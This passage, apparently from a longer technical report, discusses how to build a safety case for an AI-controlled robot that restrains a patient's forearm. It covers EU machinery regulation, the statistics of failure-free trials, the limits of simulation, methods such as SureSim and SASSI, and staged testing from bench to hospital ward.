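- Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment they need. A hospital could use a small dummy forearm to check release times every week.

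The requirement that no piece held by the machine may fall or be ejected after a power failure could lead to an unsafe design. Factory grippers tend to stay closed for this reason. The padded rest would support a patient's forearm if the gripper opened, but an engineer who copied a factory design could satisfy the wording and trap the patient.

The European Union also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately, for example through speech, gestures or facial expressions, and to explain their planned actions to operators. Under its definitions, the nurse is an operator and the patient is an "exposed person". A robot that told only the nurse what it was about to do might therefore comply, but the safety case should require it to tell the patient too.

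The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes the Machinery Regulation, rather than the AI Act, the main source of technical rules for high-risk AI in machines. The European Commission must add those rules to the machinery requirements, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use the standards written for the AI Act.

If the forearm robot counts as a medical device, EU medical device law comes first, but that law also applies the machinery requirements where they are more specific than its own. The amendment kept medical devices under the AI Act, whose rules for high-risk AI in them apply from 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation exempts prototypes built for temporary research use in a laboratory, so it does not cover the early bench tests. It also exempts machines specially designed for police purposes, which would include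 a robot built to restrain suspects.

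## Why physical results decide, how many are needed, and what simulation is for

A simulator can run thousands of holds overnight, while the test bench might manage 20 an hour. The argument for doing the slow tests anyway has three premises:

1. A simulated result follows from a model of the contact and of the person.
2. Errors in that model change the quantities in the safety case, such as grip force, skin pressure and release time.
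3. Only physical measurements can show how large those errors are.

If all three are true, simulation alone cannot support the safety case. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view of robots in general and calls real trials the "gold standard". *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, describes physical evaluation as indispensable for behaviour that depends on contact, timing or the robot's body. Both also recommend simulation, which is consistent with this argument as long as simulation is not the only evidence.

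### Objections to the argument

The model behind a simulated result includes the code that marks each trial as a success or a failure, which engineers may overlook. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe an audit of seven simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One benchmark counted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin. After the auditors' corrections, one policy's success rate on a group of tasks rose from 0.4 to 53.2 percent.

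A bench test uses the real robot and models only the patient, with a dummy arm, whereas a simulator has to model the robot as well.

The premise about errors holds for force and release time but much less for the robot's decisions, which depend on the language model's visual and audio input. Errors can also be on the safe side. If engineers knew that their simulator always overstated the grip force, they could trust a simulated pass, but they would need measurements to know this.

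Li and colleagues report that researchers rarely measure whether success in simulation carries over to the real robot. In one study that did, programs developed in simulated copies of real tasks succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones, so the failure rate more than doubled. In a medical example, tests on recorded data appeared to support a controller for a robotic endoscope, but it completed none of 16 physical insertion attempts, each of which ended in an emergency stop.

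Engineers in other industries could object to the third premise, because they already use simulation as safety evidence. The University of York's *Using simulation*, guidance for makers of cobots, notes that simulation has spread to fields ranging from healthcare to autonomous vehicles. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers certify some aircraft seats by simulating a crash. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials of software that controls insulin pumps.

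In both cases, though, physical measurements came first. Seat manufacturers have to validate their models against real crash tests, and the diabetes researchers built their simulator from clinical data. The pump software still had to go through trials on people. These precedents show that engineers don't have to measure every case once they know how large a simulator's errors are. Nobody appears to have compared a simulator with measurements from people held by a robot. If somebody did, and the simulated forces stayed within 10 percent of the real ones across many patients and grips, a manufacturer could reasonably use that simulator for new cases within the same range.

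Another objection to physical tests is that some cases are too dangerous to stage. Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, recommend simulation partly because it endangers only virtual operators. Using a dummy removes much of this difficulty, since engineers can crush or twist it as often as they like. A dummy cannot panic, but a simulation of panic could not be checked, because nobody can stage a real patient's panic to compare it with. For panic, the safety case has to rely on protections that work however the patient behaves, such as a spring that opens the grippers.

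The last objection is that laboratory tests don't reproduce the conditions of a hospital ward. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* acknowledges that physical tests last a limited time and cover a limited range of scenarios. On a ward, the nurse may be in a hurry, a patient in the next bed may shout "stop", and the network may slow down at shift change. The objection is correct, but it also applies to simulation, because a simulated ward contains only what somebody thought to include. Good laboratory results can justify supervised use on a ward, which is the only way to find out what the tests missed.

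### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the robot fails to release the patient in a fraction p of all holds. If the trials are independent, the chance that n trials in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so engineers can find the failure rate at which the run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value of p is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation.

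| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1 hour |
| 59 | 5% | 3 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 15 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 150 hours |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1,498 hours |

Twenty trials, a common number in robotics research, therefore could not rule out that the robot traps one patient in seven. Bounding the rate of failed releases at 0.1 percent takes about four working weeks on one bench, which is practical for a medical device. In a hospital group that carried out 10,000 holds a year, that bound would still allow up to ten failed releases annually.

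Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95 percent confidence means a robot with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5 percent chance of completing the test without a failure. The figure is easily misread as the probability that the robot is safe. A Bayesian analysis can give a probability for the failure rate itself, but engineers must first state what they believed before testing, and if the test produced no failures, the result depends heavily on that belief.

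Engineers must also decide in advance what counts as a clean trial. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* distinguishes "unsafe success", in which the robot completes its task by breaking a safety limit, from "safe failure", in which it gives up without endangering anyone. If the nurse finishes the dressing but the grip exceeded its limit, the trial is an unsafe success and ends the clean run. A needless refusal is usually a safe failure, and engineers should count it separately.

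The records need the same detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that logs showing when software failed, but not how, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. For the forearm robot, a log entry that reads only "release error" could mean that the grippers stayed shut or that they opened while the nurse was cutting a bandage.

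If one trial fails, engineers cannot leave it out of the results. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 trials to reach the 0.1 percent bound. If they repair the fault instead, the robot is no longer the one they tested, so the count of failure-free trials restarts for every claim the repair could affect.

### When the failure rate has to be very low

*Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo, an American self-driving car company, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and over 10 billion in simulation. If simulated miles counted as real ones, Waymo would have driven more than 36 times the required distance. Zhao and colleagues instead treated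 failure-free simulation as a reason for more confidence before road testing began.

The forearm robot has an advantage over a self-driving car because engineers can test its protections separately. In the earlier example, failure rates of 1 in 100 for the language model and 1 in 1,000 for the safety-rated controller led to harm in 1 of 100,000 holds. Showing that rate for the whole robot would take almost 300,000 trials without harm, or about 15,000 hours. Testing the parts would take only 299 trials of the model's decisions and 2,995 trials in which the controller receives harmful commands, all without a failure.

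Multiplying the two bounds reduces the confidence to about 90 percent, because each bound has a 5 percent chance of error. The multiplication is valid only if the harmful commands in the test resemble those the model would send, and if the two failures are independent.

### Why 300 trials may be worth only a few

The formula assumes that one trial tells engineers nothing about the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens when failures come in clusters. In their model, p is still the overall failure rate, and λ is the chance that one failure is followed by another. The chance of n clean trials is then

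(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals p, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that fails in 1 percent of holds then has a 4.9 percent chance of completing 300 trials with no failures. If half of all failures are followed by another (λ = 0.5), the chance is 22 percent. If λ is 0.9, it is 73 percent, so a robot that fails the 1 percent standard would usually appear to meet it.

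Failures are likely to cluster on a test bench. A hot motor, a drifting sensor or a congested network could cause a dozen late releases in one afternoon and none for the rest of the week. Salako and Zhao note that engineers often justify assuming independence by arguing that the system and its surroundings effectively reset between uses. Putting the dummy back in place and clearing the model's memory resets part of the system but doesn't cool the gearbox. Engineers should therefore spread the trials over many days and several copies of the robot, with grippers at different stages of wear, and check whether failures or near misses cluster.

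The trials must also resemble real use. In the standard method that Salako and Zhao describe, engineers draw test cases at random from the operational profile, a description of what the system will encounter and how often. Suppose one patient in 50 has a tremor that interrupts the steady pull that should open the grippers. If the release fails in half of the holds on these patients, the overall failure rate is 1 percent. Engineers could run 10,000 trials on a dummy that never trembles without finding the fault.

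Engineers may want to test tremor much more often than it occurs, because the robot is likely to fail there. This is sensible if they report the failure rate for each type of patient separately and weight the rates by how common each type is when combining them. If they pool 300 easy trials and 20 difficult ones into a single total, the result is a failure rate for a mix of patients that does not match the real one.

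### What a model update does to the count

A clean run is evidence about the robot that produced it. If the language model changes afterwards, engineers have to decide how much of that evidence still counts. This makes it harder to support the fifth sub-claim, that the evidence applies to the deployed hardware and model version.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports that engineers often either reuse all of their old evidence after a change or discard it. The paper proposes a middle course and illustrates it with a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and now has to operate in summer. It assumes 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, then uses the prior belief that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit its assumptions.

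In their example, 1,000 clean winter trials are worth about 120 clean summer ones. Adding the winter trials to 200 summer trials raises their confidence from 84 to 90 percent that the car fails in at most 1 of 1,000 trials. More winter trials would add very little, because they cannot remove the doubt about whether the car fails more often in summer.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car's software the same and left updates to future work. Confidence that a new language model is no worse than the old one would be harder to justify than confidence about the weather. A new version can be better on average but worse at one thing, such as recognising an indirect request to let go. The unexplained change in GPT-6 Astra's RoboHarm results shows how quickly a robot's decisions can shift. Earlier trials of the model's decisions should therefore be treated as weak evidence after an update.

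Trials of the force limit and the release button can remain valid after the model is updated if those functions are independent of it. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that a car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while its learned software changes, because simpler safety systems catch most of the software's errors. They add that new software changes which errors the safety systems have to catch. An updated robot model might, for example, open and close the grippers in quick succession, which the previous model never did. Engineers could prepare for this by including such commands in the controller tests from the start.

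Without that separation, frequent updates would make the evidence almost impossible to maintain. A run of 2,995 trials takes 150 of the 168 hours in a week. If the supplier changed the model every week, the bench would finish testing each version only 18 hours before the next arrived.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends working out what evidence a change will require before making it. For the forearm robot, a table could link each part to the tests that depend on it. New gripper pads would require new force tests, but the trials of improper orders would remain valid. A new speech recogniser would require new tests of spoken release. The hospital would also need a contract that stops the supplier from changing the model without notice.

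### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Statistics offers a way to combine simulation with physical tests. SureSim, the method that Badithela and colleagues developed, uses a small number of real trials to correct the average of a large number of simulated ones:

1. Draw a random sample of the situations the robot should handle, such as different objects in different positions.
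2. Build a simulated copy of each situation, run the policy in all of them and record its scores.
3. Choose some of the situations at random and repeat them on the real robot.
4. In each of these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one, then average the differences.
5. Add that average difference to the average of all the simulated scores.

With n pairs and N further simulated trials, the estimate is

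estimate = average of all n + N simulated scores + (1/n) × Σ(real score − simulated score)

The sum runs over the pairs. A confidence interval then allows for chance in both parts.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka Panda arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, had to handle the other objects. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. In the paired trials, the policy averaged 0.246 on the real robot and 0.188 in simulation, so the correction was +0.058. It averaged 0.174 on further simulated objects, or 0.232 after adding the correction.

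They also tested π0, a more general robot model and the predecessor of π0.5. All the tests used 60 pairs and 700 to 2,100 additional simulated trials.

| Policy and test | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, other objects | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
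| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The savings depend on the two columns of variances, because simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores. The number of pairs also limits the benefit. In one check with π0, Badithela and colleagues used up to 50,000 simulated trials, but the main version of the method gained almost nothing after the first 5,000.

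A saving of a quarter is useful, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a robot benchmark, uses the same approach. The method's intervals are also more reliable than those of some alternatives. Another technique sometimes gave narrower intervals, but in tests on artificial data they missed the true value more often than they should have, and the problem grew as the researchers added simulated data.

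The last row of the table is the closest to the forearm robot, because the real policy almost always succeeded. A robot fit for patients would fail far less often still. Suppose it exceeds the force limit in 1 of 1,000 holds. Sixty paired trials would then have a 94 percent chance of containing no such hold. They might show how often the simulator gives false alarms, but not how often it misses real harm. The rate of harm has two parts:

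P(harm) = P(harm that the simulator predicts) + P(harm that the simulator misses)

More simulated trials can put an upper limit on the rate of predicted harm, since it cannot be more common than the simulator's alarms, but only real trials can do this for missed harm. By the formula for clean trials, 60 real trials without harm still leave a rate of missed harm of up to 4.9 percent. Without a simulator, engineers would have drawn the same limit for harm in general from those trials.

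Recording the peak force in each pair would give engineers more information than a pass or a fail, and they could then use SureSim to improve their estimate of the average force. But the rare highest forces injure patients, and the average correction does not show whether the simulator underestimates these more than ordinary forces. Engineers could also choose pairs in which the simulator predicts an unsafe hold. This is a good way to find faults, but it misses holds that the simulator wrongly predicts are safe.

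### Finding dangerous situations in simulation

Simulation is more useful for finding out what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does. SASSI, the method from the University of York's project on uncaged cobots, uses simulation this way. Lesage and Alexander applied it to a simulated factory cell in which a robot arm moves between an operator's bench and a welder. They removed the cell's safety walls and relied on a sensor that stopped the arm when somebody entered.

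They began with a manual safety analysis that listed hazards, such as a collision, and unsafe control actions, such as moving the arm while something blocks its path. They turned each item into a rule that software could check. One hazard, for example, was defined as the arm being close to a person or object while moving faster than the limit for that distance. A search program then ran the simulation with different positions of the arm and the operator, and with the arm's speed limit active or inactive, and checked the rules.

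To measure how thorough the tests were, SASSI counts which combinations of conditions have occurred. Each condition can be true or false, so N conditions have 2ᴺ combinations. If the analysis has m conditions in total,

coverage = combinations observed / (2ᴺ × number of ways to choose N conditions from m)

Suppose the forearm robot has ten conditions that can each be true or false, including "the patient is pulling", "a camera is blocked", "the power is off" and "scissors are near the skin". These form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of true and false, which makes 180 combinations. If the tests have produced 153 of them, coverage is 85 percent. The list of the 27 missing combinations is more useful than the percentage, because it might include a power cut while the patient is pulling.

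Lesage and Alexander ran 6,000 simulations, and each batch of 1,000 took about five hours on a laptop. Every hazard on their list occurred at least once. The runs covered 75 percent of the states of single conditions and about 55 percent of the pairwise combinations. Full coverage was impossible because some combinations cannot happen. For example, an operator cannot stand at the bench and the welder at the same time.

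The search found that the arm could reach outside its cell and hit the operator, and could also hit an operator standing at the bench. In some runs, the operator collided with an arm that was not moving. The safety analysis included no unsafe action that explained these collisions, because it covered what the robot might do wrong but not how the operator moved. An analysis of the forearm robot could easily have the same gap, since the patient's movements matter as much as the robot's.

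Using earlier results to choose the next simulation added little over choosing at random. The guided methods covered between 54.1 and 55.0 percent of the paired combinations, and random choice covered 54.8 percent. Lesage and Alexander suggest that a less hazardous setup would have tested guided search better, because almost any starting position in theirs led to some kind of trouble.

Their simulator counted any touch as a collision, whatever the speed or weight of the arm. That is enough to show where contact can occur, but not to predict injury. Engineers could use an equally simple model to check whether the forearm robot's arms can come to rest on the patient's chest if she slumps forward, and then measure the force in a bench test.

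Simulated faults need not be realistic in detail either. The University of York guidance gives the example of an oily part that slips from a gripper. An accurate model of the oil would be expensive, so engineers can make the simulated gripper drop the part at random and check whether the robot reacts safely. For the forearm robot, they could jam one gripper at random moments without modelling the dirt or wear that would cause the jam.

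Simulation can also catch unsafe behaviour that a success rate doesn't measure, if someone writes rules to detect it. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark that checked simulated robots for safety violations as well as success. Policies that completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks still behaved unsafely in 18 to 28 percent of trials. Every new version of the forearm robot's model could go through such checks overnight. Only versions without a serious failure would go on to physical testing, which would still be required.

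The guidance warns that a simulation in which nothing goes wrong does not demonstrate safety. Coverage has the same weakness, because it measures only the conditions that somebody listed. If the list omits fainting, even 100% coverage would provide no evidence about how the robot behaves when a patient faints.

### From the simulator to the ward and back

Testing in stages lets engineers use simulation and physical trials for what each does best. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends starting with written requirements and offline tests of the model, then moving to simulation, real components connected to simulated ones, controlled physical tests and a limited pilot. Each stage adds realism, but also cost and potential harm. In the survey's process, engineers also use physical failures to create new scenarios for the simulator, and simulated results to choose which physical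 tests to run first.

Suppose a gripper on the bench fails to open during a power cut because the dummy is pulling sideways. The engineers measure the load at which it jams and add that behaviour to the simulator. They then search thousands of simulated holds for other movements that could produce the same load, and find that a patient trying to stand up would. They confirm this on the bench and redesign the gripper. They would not have known about the jam without the bench test, and might have fixed it only for sideways pulls if they had not used the simulator to look for other causes.

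Li and colleagues describe systems that already work this way. SimEX develops a robot's programs in simulation, corrects the simulator with a few physical trials, and then uses the corrected simulator to diagnose failures and screen repairs. With about ten minutes of real-robot time, it learned tasks such as folding a towel. In the endoscopy project, an AI agent used physical results labelled by people to improve the controller over four versions, from 2 successful insertions in 21 attempts to 17.

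Engineers have to keep some physical trials out of the data they use to adjust the simulator. A simulator adjusted until it reproduces 50 failures will agree with those 50, so only the trials they kept out can show whether its predictions have improved. A hundred simulated variants of one jam still represent one fault. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends grouping generated cases by cause, so that engineers don't mistake repetition for broad coverage.

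The pilot on the ward can grow gradually in the same way. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal for self-driving cars called "confidence bootstrapping". Early use is limited enough to keep the risk low, and each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat larger one. A hospital could begin with 50 closely supervised holds, then allow 200, and increase the number only while the holds remain safe.

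A ward pilot with no recorded failures does not necessarily show that the robot is safe, because a nurse who opens the grippers at the first sign of discomfort may prevent the failures the pilot was meant to find. The hospital should therefore also log each time a nurse steps in. If the robot was slow to respond to a patient with a weak voice, the engineers can simulate the request with hundreds of voices and phrasings, test the worst cases on the bench, and keep those cases in the test set for every later version of the model.
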